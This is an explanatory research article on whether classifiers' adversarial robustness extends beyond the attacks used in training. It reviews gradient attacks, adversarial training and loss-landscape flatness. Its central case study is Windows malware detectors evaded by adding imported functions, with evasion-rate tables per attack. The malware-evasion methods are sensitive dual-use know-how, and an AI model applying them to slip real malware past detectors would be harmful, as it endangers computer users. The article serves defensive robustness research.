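# Visual diagnostics for whether a classifier's robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training

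## What it means for robustness to extend beyond the training attacks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malicious" for a file. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs that somebody has deliberately altered. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 6.4% after a simple algorithm had shifted each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

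An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limits matter, because without them an attacker could swap the cat for a truck and claim a success. The feasible set states them: for an input $x$, it is the collection $S(x)$ of all altered versions that the attacker is allowed to use. For images, researchers mostly choose

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

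which means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. (The name for this set is an $\ell_\infty$ ball.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The ball is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and a rough one. As Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out, a slightly rotated picture looks the same to a person too, yet its pixel values can differ a great deal from the original's. Other domains need feasible sets of another shape altogether. Someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, for instance.

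An attack method is an algorithm that searches the feasible set for a change that raises the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Two attack methods come up constantly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make matters worse, and takes one full-sized step that way:

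$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and projects the input back into the feasible set whenever a step leaves it. It usually begins at a random point in the set, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times. FGSM and PGD can search the same feasible set, but PGD searches it more thoroughly.

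### Training against a search algorithm

Adversarial training is training on attacked inputs that the training procedure generates afresh against the current model. The result is a hardened model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a saddle-point problem, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

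For an input $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum is the loss on the worst altered version in the feasible set, and finding it is the attacker's problem. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over inputs drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible. The formula doesn't specify an attack method. If a model brought the inner maximum close to zero for every input, the feasible set would contain no adversarial examples for any algorithm to find.

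In practice nobody computes that maximum for a large network. As a function of the altered input, the loss has many separate peaks, and trying every member of the feasible set is hopeless. In the malware setting of Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, the number of feasible versions of a file doubles with every feature that the file lacks. So the training procedure runs an attack method, here the training attack, and uses whatever that method finds. Write $A_\theta(x)$ for the version it returns. Since $A_\theta(x)$ is only one member of the feasible set,

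$$L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, ideally by reducing the loss throughout the feasible set. But the left-hand side also falls if the loss drops only at the points where the training attack tends to land, with high peaks remaining elsewhere. The training loss looks much the same in either case.

How much this matters depends on how good the search is. Mądry and colleagues made a serious case for PGD by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone, but conceded that isolated points of higher loss might exist. PGD training has held up well since, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still treats it as the de facto standard.

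This argument has limits. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a network trained against seven-step PGD kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The attack method and feasible set were the same, but the search ran longer. The finding that peaks cluster is also limited to pixel-bounded changes. When Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate and shift images instead, gradient-based search kept stopping at minor peaks, and trying a grid of angles and shifts was a much stronger attack.

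### Three meanings of "robust generalisation"

Generalisation ordinarily means that performance on the training data carries over to unseen data. When a model faces an attacker, more than one property can carry over. Papers have used "robust generalisation" for at least three of these properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The most conservative meaning is generalisation to new data under the same attack method. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images until it fitted them completely, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. They attribute this gap partly to a shortage of data. For a simple model with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, they proved that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed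 for a robust one grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. Longer training does not close the gap and can widen it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on CIFAR-10 test images attacked with ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end.

Training against one attack method can leave a classifier with no robustness to another, even within the same feasible set. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM steps that started from the unaltered image. It correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered test images, but 0.00% under a PGD attack with the same $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. Starting the single step from a random point in the feasible set raised accuracy against PGD to 44.01%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. When they doubled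 the step size to 16/255 and kept the random start, accuracy against PGD fell back to 0.00%.

They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, distinguish it from the overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied because the model overfits to the weaker attack method, not to the training data. In their FGSM run, the collapse came around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images, while accuracy against PGD fell sharply, so testing on new images with FGSM alone would have shown an improvement.

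Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also examined the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the model's answer changes from one class to another. After the collapse, a new stretch of boundary had appeared along the direction of the FGSM step, so a short step landed among misclassified inputs while the full step passed over them. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in terms of loss, which the model can lower in the narrow regions that a training attack with a fixed step size reaches while leaving it high in the rest of the ball. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves inputs towards the nearest boundary, no new boundary appeared along the step. Instead, the steps became too short to have any effect. The same loss of robustness came from two quite different geometries, which makes it hard to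 recognise by a characteristic shape.

In the most demanding sense, robustness extends beyond the training attacks when it generalises to a new feasible set. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to small rotations and shifts, and that the damage from the two accumulates when an attacker combines them. Even a larger budget $\varepsilon$ makes a new feasible set. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others, and that training at a high budget lowers both accuracy on unaltered inputs and robustness at low budgets.

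For some tasks, no training method can make a classifier robust to two kinds of attack at once. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a task in which each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. An attacker who can change every feature a little can reverse the correlation of all the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. An attacker with a limit on the total change can flip the strong feature but then cannot alter the weak ones. A defence against either attack therefore has to rely on the features that the other attack corrupts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, averaged over the two attacks, every classifier for this task errs at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The task is artificial, and they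 do not claim that real data must behave this way, but they also found milder trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A claim about a new feasible set has the earlier problem too, because it depends on the attack method used to search that set. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model, adversarially trained within an $\ell_\infty$ ball, kept quite good accuracy when they bounded the Euclidean size of the change instead. Tramèr and Boneh later showed that MNIST models trained this way tend to have masked gradients under other norms, so gradient-based search fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Some of the apparent robustness in such results may therefore be due to a weak search of the new set.

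Papers define "robust generalisation" differently. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses the term only for robustness to perturbation types absent from training, which is generalisation to a new feasible set. *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018), an MIT study that tried to visualise robustness, defines it in a footnote as performance on unseen data and unseen attacks together. All the attack methods in that study search the same feasible set, so its results on unseen attacks cover new search algorithms but not new kinds of change by the attacker.

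### What a visual diagnostic would have to do

A held-out attack is an attack method not used to train the model being tested. It may search the same feasible set as the training attack in a new way, or search a different set. A visual diagnostic is supposed to warn that a hardened model will fail against held-out attacks of either kind, using information available at training time: the weights, the training data, and the attacked inputs the training attack produced. Huang and colleagues asked, in nearly the same terms, whether pictures drawn from the training set could reveal how a model would do on the test set.

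Teymourian and colleagues propose a numerical early warning for catastrophic overfitting. They compare the gradients of the loss at the start and end of the single attack step. The two gradients point the same way if the loss rises in a straight slope between those points, but not if the loss surface bends sharply. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the gradients started to drop at about batch 3,775 (a batch is the small group of examples used for one update of the weights), while the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. The measure adds almost no computation, since training already computes both gradients. But it tests for one known failure, in the region the training attack already covers, and there is no obvious reason why it should detect a weakness to rotations.

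Pictures provide less specific assurance, and researchers disagree about which to trust, if any. Some look for flatness, meaning that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly from their trained values, and expect a flat model's robustness to extend to attacks it was not trained on. Others find the position of attacked inputs relative to the decision boundary more informative, and consider inputs deep inside the correct region a better sign than inputs near its edge. Still others hold that, without a formal bound for unforeseen attacks, only direct tests on held-out attacks can show whether robustness extends to new ones. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a suite of attacks for such tests in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and advised against training on them. Huang and colleagues' pictures can be used to compare these views on one set of models, because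 they show malware detectors whose evasion rates Al-Dujaili and colleagues had already measured for each attack.

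## The malware detectors and their evasion rates

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six Windows malware detectors that differed only in how they were hardened, then measured how often each of five attacks got malicious files past each detector. The resulting grid of evasion rates is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because the attacks vary a lot in strength.

### Programs as lists of imported functions

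The detectors classify Portable Executable (PE) files, the standard format for Windows programs. The malicious files came from VirusShare, a malware repository, and the benign ones from download sites. The team labeled the files with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many virus scanners. They counted a file as benign if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if more than half did, and excluded the ambiguous files in between. From the resulting 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign files, they took 19,000 of each and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

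A program opens files, connects to networks and so on by calling functions in the Windows API, and a PE file lists the functions it imports. The team found 22,761 distinct functions across the whole collection, so they represented each file as a vector $x\in\{0,1\}^m$ with $m=22{,}761$, where a 1 means that the file imports that function. This vector is the detector's only input. The detector is a plain neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units and two outputs, one for benign and one for malicious. The hardened and unhardened models differ little in ordinary accuracy. The unhardened model classified 91.9% of the test files correctly, and the five hardened models scored between 90.8% and 92.1%.

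The attacker may add features to a malicious file but may not remove any. In symbols, the feasible set and its size are

$$S(x)=\{\bar{x}\in\{0,1\}^m : x\wedge\bar{x}=x\},\qquad |S(x)|=2^{\,m-\sum_j x_j}.$$

The condition on the left compares the vectors feature by feature and requires every 1 in $x$ to stay a 1. With three features, the file $[1,0,0]$ has four allowed versions: itself, $[1,1,0]$, $[1,0,1]$ and $[1,1,1]$. The file $[0,1,1]$ has two. A real program that imports 100 functions has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions, a number with more than 6,800 digits.

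*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains the rule against removals by noting that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a binary automatically, but removing an import requires the source code, which someone who bought the malware ready-made may not have. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues kept the rule in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (2020), a follow-up co-written by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, because nobody can tell from the vector alone whether a removal would break the program. Some researchers allow removals, arguing that a malware author can implement the same behaviour in another way. Podschwadt and Takabi tested such attacks in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) but considered them far more work for the attacker.

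The feasible set for malware has no budget $\varepsilon$, unlike the pixel-bounded sets used for images. Nobody looks at the binary content of malware, so a heavily altered file serves the attacker about as well as a lightly altered one. An attacker could add every import of a popular benign program, or even all 22,761 functions. The feasible set therefore contains a very large number of files and extends very far from the original, and an attack method that stays close to the original explores only a small part of it.

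### Four ways of searching the same set

Al-Dujaili and colleagues devised four attack methods for these vectors. Each starts from the unaltered file and takes 50 steps, guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The gradient treats each feature as continuous, but only the values 0 and 1 correspond to real files, so a derivative gives only a rough indication of how changing a feature from 0 to 1 would affect the loss.

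Two of the methods adapt FGSM by taking many small steps and then rounding. In dFGSM (the d is for deterministic), each step moves every feature up or down by 0.02 according to the sign of its derivative, keeping values between 0 and 1. After the last step, dFGSM sets values above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, then restores any original feature that was removed. Fifty steps of 0.02 are just enough to move a feature from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

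The randomised version, rFGSM, takes the same steps but draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. If an absent feature moves up for 35 steps and down for 15, it ends at 0.4. dFGSM will always leave that feature out, while rFGSM will add it 40% of the time. Repeated runs of rFGSM on one file can therefore give different results, even against the same model. Both methods use the original file if the altered version has a lower loss.

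Bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA) skip the values in between and jump from one allowed vector to another. At each step, BGA adds every absent feature whose derivative is at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is the root mean square of all the derivatives. BCA changes only the single feature with the most promising derivative. For a feature that is present, the possible change is a removal, so both methods reverse the sign of its derivative before comparing. They can take back a feature that they added earlier, but the add-only rule immediately restores any feature of the original file. At the end, each method returns the vector with the highest loss among those it visited.

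Suppose a file is $x=[1,0,0]$ and its gradient is $(0.1,\,0.5,\,0.4)$. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{0.01+0.25+0.16}\approx 0.648$, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a BGA threshold of about 0.374. The second and third derivatives exceed this threshold, so BGA sets both bits and arrives at $[1,1,1]$. BCA sets only the second bit and arrives at $[1,1,0]$. It would need another step, with a newly computed gradient, to set the third. The difference is larger on real files because BCA can add at most 50 features over a whole run, while BGA and the two FGSM variants have no such limit.

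The fifth attack came from outside the team. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues had published it in 2017 for Android malware. It also adds one feature per step, but selects the feature that most increases the network's benign output instead of the one that most increases the loss.

Each training batch held eight malicious and eight benign files. The training attack altered only the malicious ones, because people who write benign files have no reason to make them look malicious. The team kept the weights from the point in training with the lowest validation loss. The validation step in their released code (ALFA-group, *robust-adv-malware-detection*, 2018) also uses the training attack, so the held-out attacks didn't affect training or which weights the team kept.

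### The evasion rates

The table shows the percentage of the 3,800 malicious test files that each model classified as benign. Each row is a model, named after its training attack, and each column is an attack used in testing. Bold marks entries where the training and testing attacks are the same.

| Model | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
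| dFGSM | 6.4 | **6.4** | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | **5.9** | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | **7.6** | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | **7.9** | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | **15.6** |

Every hardened model resists its own training attack almost perfectly. The evasion rates under that attack, shown in bold, exceed the no-attack rates by at most 1.6 percentage points, and by 0.3 or less for four of the five models. Testing each model only against its training attack would suggest that all five had been hardened successfully, but their evasion rates against held-out attacks range from 5.9% to 99.5%.

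The rFGSM model comes closest to general robustness. It has the lowest evasion rate against every attack except dFGSM and Grosse's, and for each of those, only the model trained on that attack does better. The rFGSM and dFGSM methods differ only in their final rounding, which is random in rFGSM and deterministic in dFGSM. Yet the rFGSM attack gets 21.1% of files past the dFGSM model, while the dFGSM attack gets 7.0% past the rFGSM model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues credit the random rounding for this result, since it exposes the model to a range of versions close to the one the deterministic attack would produce. The rFGSM model is still not safe, as Grosse's attack gets 35.0% of files past it.

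BCA training gave very little protection against attacks other than BCA, partly because BCA is a weak attack. It evades the undefended model only 41.7% of the time, while each of the other attacks evades it 99.7% of the time. BCA also makes at most 50 additions to the original file, so a model trained on its output isn't exposed to the heavily altered files that the FGSM variants and BGA can produce.

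But the limit of 50 additions can't be the whole explanation, because Grosse's attack also ran for 50 steps with one addition per step, and it got 99.7% of files past the undefended model. The definition of BCA suggests a possible cause, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not discuss. BCA chooses among present features as well as absent ones. If removing one of the file's original imports appears to be the most effective change, BCA selects it, but the add-only rule restores the import. The vector and gradient are then unchanged, so BCA repeats the same choice until its steps run out. Grosse's attack, as implemented in the released code, chooses only from absent features, so it cannot get stuck this way.

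It is unknown how often BCA stalls, but it also did badly against Android malware detectors. Podschwadt and Takabi attacked undefended detectors on two collections of Android apps. Without any attack, 5.6% and 11.7% of malicious apps escaped detection. BCA raised these figures only to 12.7% and 13.7%, while Grosse's attack reached 32.8% and 100%, even with a limit of 25 additions. In the same study, BGA did not increase evasion on either collection, though it had evaded the undefended Windows detector almost every time. An attack's strength apparently varies between datasets.

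The add-only rule also allows attacks other than these five. Verwer and colleagues reported on a competition that used the same 22,761 features and described the winning method, GRAMS, which adds features in groups, doubling the group size when the loss goes up and halving it when the loss does not. They trained new rFGSM and BGA models for the comparison. The rFGSM attack got 8.0% of files past the new rFGSM model and 19.9% past the new BGA model, fairly close to the original 5.9% and 17.8%. Three variants of GRAMS got between 42.4% and 63.6% past the rFGSM model, and between 53.8% and 90.8% past the BGA model. The low figures in the rFGSM row are therefore partly due to the weakness of the attacks in the columns.

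More recent work on Android malware finds a similar problem and attributes it partly to rounding. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, argue that simple deterministic or random rounding discards much of what a gradient-based search has found. When they adapted a well-known image attack to binary features, a more careful rounding scheme raised its success rate against an rFGSM-hardened detector from 26.10% to 68.36%. Their own attack, designed for binary features, reached 99.45% against the same detector with no limit on the number of changes.

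### A ranking that depends on the attacks counted

Testing whether a picture reveals robustness requires a robustness ranking to compare it with. Huang and colleagues rank the five models they later visualized, from most to least robust, as rFGSM, BGA, dFGSM, BCA and undefended. They cite their test results for this ranking but do not explain how they combined the columns. rFGSM is clearly first, but second and third place depend on which attacks are counted.

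Consider the average evasion rate over the other three in-house attacks, meaning those that Al-Dujaili and colleagues devised themselves, without the model's own training attack:

$$\text{dFGSM model: }\frac{21.1+7.3+27.4}{3}=18.6,\qquad \text{BGA model: }\frac{39.6+17.8+10.9}{3}\approx 22.8.$$

On this measure the dFGSM model is the more robust of the two, contrary to the published order. Adding Grosse's attack reverses the result:

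$$\text{dFGSM model: }\frac{55.8+99.2}{4}\approx 38.8,\qquad \text{BGA model: }\frac{68.3+68.4}{4}\approx 34.2.$$

Comparing the models by their worst in-house evasion rate instead of their average still doesn't show which one does better against Grosse's attack. The worst in-house rate is 27.4% for the dFGSM model and 39.6% for the BGA model, but including Grosse's attack raises these to 99.2% and 68.4%.

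The in-house averages are arguably unfair to the BGA model because they include the dFGSM attack for it but not for the dFGSM model, which trained on that attack. On rFGSM and BCA, the in-house attacks that neither model trained on, the BGA model has lower evasion rates (17.8% against 21.1%, and 10.9% against 27.4%). Ranking the models by their averages or by these two shared attacks is defensible, depending on the purpose. The shared attacks give a reasonable comparison of the training methods, but someone choosing a detector to deploy also needs to account for dFGSM, which gets 39.6% of files past the BGA model.

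Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. The 0.3-percentage-point difference between the dFGSM and BGA models under the BGA attack, for example, amounts to about eleven files out of 3,800. The released code trains each model once with a fixed random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

These results limit what we can conclude from the pictures of these models. Huang and colleagues drew them using files from only the four in-house attacks. If a picture puts the BGA model ahead of the dFGSM model, it matches the published order but contradicts the average for the in-house attacks it shows. Separating the rFGSM model from the BCA model is a fairer test of a picture, but a much easier one, because those two models are so far apart.

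### Blind-spot coverage

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also proposed a number that a developer could compute during training, without any held-out attack. They use "blind spots" for regions of the input space where the decision boundary is inaccurate because the model has seen no training examples there. A training attack that produces many different altered files should leave fewer such regions. For an attack method $A$, the blind-spot covering number is

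$$N_{BS}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{y\,|S^*_A(x)|}{2^{\,m-\sum_j x_j}}\right],$$

where $S^*_A(x)$ is the set of distinct versions of $x$ that the attack produces over the whole of training. The label $y$ is 1 for malicious files and 0 for benign ones, so benign files contribute nothing. If training had produced three of the four allowed versions of $[1,0,0]$, that file would contribute 0.75.

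For real files, this fraction is effectively zero. The training set has 11,400 malicious files, so an attack can produce at most 1.71 million versions of them over the team's 150 training passes, while the number of possible versions has thousands of digits. The team therefore reported a ratio instead, dividing the number of distinct malicious vectors that appeared in training by the same count for the undefended model.

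To count them, they used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items have already appeared. The filter maps each item to a few positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. If all of an item's bits are already on, the filter treats it as a repeat. Occasionally, earlier items have already switched on all of a new item's bits, so the count can be slightly too low, but the filter never counts a true repeat as new.

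The table sets this relative coverage beside each model's average evasion rate over the attacks it did not train on, Grosse's included.

| Model | Relative coverage | Average held-out evasion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| BGA | 3.5 | 34.2 |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 38.8 |
| Grosse | 1.6 | 47.6 |
| BCA | 1.0 | 97.4 |
| Undefended | 1.0 | 88.1 |

Among the five hardened models, higher coverage always goes with lower evasion, and the order matches the one Huang and colleagues published. Al-Dujaili and colleagues take the correlation as support for their idea, but with only five models it is suggestive at best. It also depends on a ranking in which the BGA and dFGSM models change places if Grosse's attack is left out.

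The released code also drops most of any long vector before passing it to the filter. It converts the vector to text using the Python library NumPy, which by default shortens any array of more than 1,000 entries to the first three and the last three, and nothing in the code changes that setting. Two versions of a file that differ only in the middle entries would therefore count as the same. With six visible features, the filter could distinguish at most $2^6=64$ vectors. A trial run on the code's small synthetic dataset would not have exposed the fault, because that dataset has only eight features. If the published coverage figures came from this version of the code, they describe six of the 22,761 features, and their agreement with the ranking may be largely luck.

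Even a correct count would increase with variety, whether or not the new versions were useful for training. A procedure that added features at random would produce a new vector almost every time and score far higher than rFGSM. Yet when Podschwadt and Takabi tried adding features at random as an attack, it got almost no additional apps past their detectors, so few of the files would have been hard to classify for a model trained on them. Coverage measures how many versions a model was trained on. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledged that it does not capture where those versions lie relative to benign files, and Huang and colleagues gave the lack of information about location as a reason for drawing the models instead.

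## The view that a flat loss landscape signals broader robustness

The weight loss landscape is the way the loss changes as a model's weights move away from their trained values. Training finds weights that give a low loss on the training data, but the best weights for the test data are usually a little different because the examples differ. If the landscape is steep, even this small difference raises the test loss a lot, whereas if it is flat, the trained weights do almost as well on the test data as the best ones would. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) gives this reason for expecting flat models to generalise, and applies it to adversarial training, where the loss that matters is the loss on attacked inputs.

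So far the argument only concerns new data. It would extend to new attacks if a held-out attack produced a slightly shifted copy of the loss surface that the training attack produces. A more direct argument treats a change in the input as a change in the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate it with a linear model, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $w$. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ to $x+Mx$ for some matrix $M$. Then

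$$w(x+Mx) = (w+wM)\,x,$$

so the altered input has exactly the effect that the original input would have had with slightly different weights. If the loss is flat around $w$, it stays low at $w+wM$ and the attack fails. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the attacker found the change, and this is the best reason to hope that flatness protects against attacks nobody has tried.

Most networks are not linear, but Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, derive a similar equivalence for nonlinear ones. For all input changes up to size $\gamma$, they construct a region of weight changes with radius

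$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\left(\frac{\sigma^{x}_{\max}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}}\right)\gamma.$$

Here $\sigma^{x}_{\max}$ measures how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input, and $\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}$ how weakly it can respond to a change in the weights. For every input change within the limit $\gamma$, some weight change in this region has the same effect on the output. If the loss is low throughout the region, it is therefore low under every attack within that limit. This condition is demanding because the flat region must be very large if the model is sensitive to its inputs, and the loss must stay low for each input separately, whereas a landscape plot shows an average over many inputs.

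### Drawing the loss around a set of weights

Even a small network has far more weights than a picture has dimensions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, put the trained weights $\theta^*$ at the centre of the plot and draw two random directions, $d$ and $e$. Each direction is a list of Gaussian random numbers, one for every weight. After rescaling both directions, they compute

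$$f(\alpha,\beta)=L(\theta^*+\alpha d+\beta e)$$

for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Every grid point is a different network, and finding its loss means running all the chosen examples through it. A flat model appears as a wide, shallow basin and a sharp one as a narrow pit. Some networks produce a jumble of peaks and ridges, which Li and colleagues call chaotic.

The rescaling is necessary because the same classifier can have many different sets of weights. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. For example, a network with one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second turns an input of 1 into the output $ab$. This output is 1 both when $a=1$ and $b=1$ and when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises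 the first network's output to 1.1 but doubles the second's to 2. A plot that moved both networks by the same distance would make the second look much sharper, although they are the same classifier. Increasing $b$ by 10% instead raises both outputs to 1.1.

Li and colleagues therefore measure each move relative to the weights it changes. Their method, filter normalisation, replaces each part of a random direction by

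$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|,$$

where $\theta_{i,j}$ is the $j$th filter of layer $i$ and $d_{i,j}$ is the matching part of the direction. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the group of weights that feeds a single unit. At $\alpha=1$, each filter has moved by a random vector as long as the filter itself.

Without filter normalisation, a plot can misrepresent how flat a real network's loss is. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the small-batch solution looked sharper, yet it still had the lower test error. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights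 more, and a move of fixed length then makes the loss look sharper because it is larger relative to the weights. With filter-normalised directions, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper, in line with their higher test error. The images were unaltered, so this supports flatness only as a sign of ordinary generalisation to new data.

Filter normalisation does not remove every artefact of this kind. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities and depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class therefore changes no prediction. Opazo (2026) proves in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this operation can make one numerical measure of flatness arbitrarily large. Adding a large vector should also make the plotted surface look sharper, because it lengthens the last-layer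 filters and a filter-normalised direction then moves them further.

### The landscapes of the malware detectors

Huang and colleagues adapted Li and colleagues' plot to five of the six malware detectors, leaving out the one trained on Grosse's attack. They varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, giving 289 grid points. At each point they averaged the loss over 250 files of each kind, all from the training data.

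Each detector has two plots. The own-attack plot uses benign files, malicious files and the attacked files from the detector's own training. The pooled-attack plot uses attacked files from all four in-house attacks, including those produced while hardening the other detectors. The undefended detector had no training attack, so its own-attack plot contains only unaltered files. Huang and colleagues drew new random directions for every plot, so a detector's two plots show different slices through its loss landscape.

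The grid covers very large changes to the weights. Even the grid points nearest the centre differ from the trained weights by 25% of the weights' size. Random vectors with many entries are usually almost perpendicular, so the corners are about $2\sqrt{2}\approx 2.8$ times the weights' size from the centre. The argument from a slight mismatch between training and test data concerns much smaller distances. Huang and colleagues also describe their directions as filter-normalised, but their published pseudocode rescales each layer as a whole. Li and colleagues compared the two schemes and found that sharpness tracked test error better with filter-wise rescaling.

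The rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM models have flat, smooth surfaces in both plots. The undefended model's surface becomes chaotic when the attacked files are included, and the BCA model's becomes more chaotic when the other attacks are added. The pooled-attack plots separate the three more robust detectors from the two that fail almost completely against held-out attacks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the link between flatness and generalisation, which they define as covering both new data and new attacks, extends to hardened models.

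The evidence for this view is thin. The landscapes separate models whose evasion rates are very far apart, and the plots that show this separation contain files from the attacks that defeat the two weak models. The three models with smooth landscapes also differ widely in how well they resist the in-house attacks, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the landscapes did not help rank them.

A developer who has only the training attack cannot draw a pooled-attack plot at all. For that developer, the crucial picture is the own-attack plot of the BCA model, and Huang and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In the text, they report a small bump near the trained weights and suggest that a bumpy surface could indicate a poorly hardened model. In the figure caption, they call the BCA model "flat but not robust" and use it to show that flatness under the training attack does not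 imply robustness. (The caption names the pooled-attack column at this point, but the description only fits the own-attack column.)

A detector hardened with BCA misses almost every malicious file under the dFGSM and rFGSM attacks. Someone checking the picture before deploying it would have seen a warning if the text is right, but false reassurance if the caption is right. Even the more favourable reading depends on a single bump, in one model, along one pair of random directions. Huang and colleagues give no rule for how large a bump has to be to count as a warning.

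### Flatness and the gap between training and test robustness

Image classifiers provide much better evidence for the flatness view. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with $\varepsilon=8/255$ for both training and testing. By the end, it classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. They note that the corresponding gap in ordinary training on unaltered images is always below ten percentage points.

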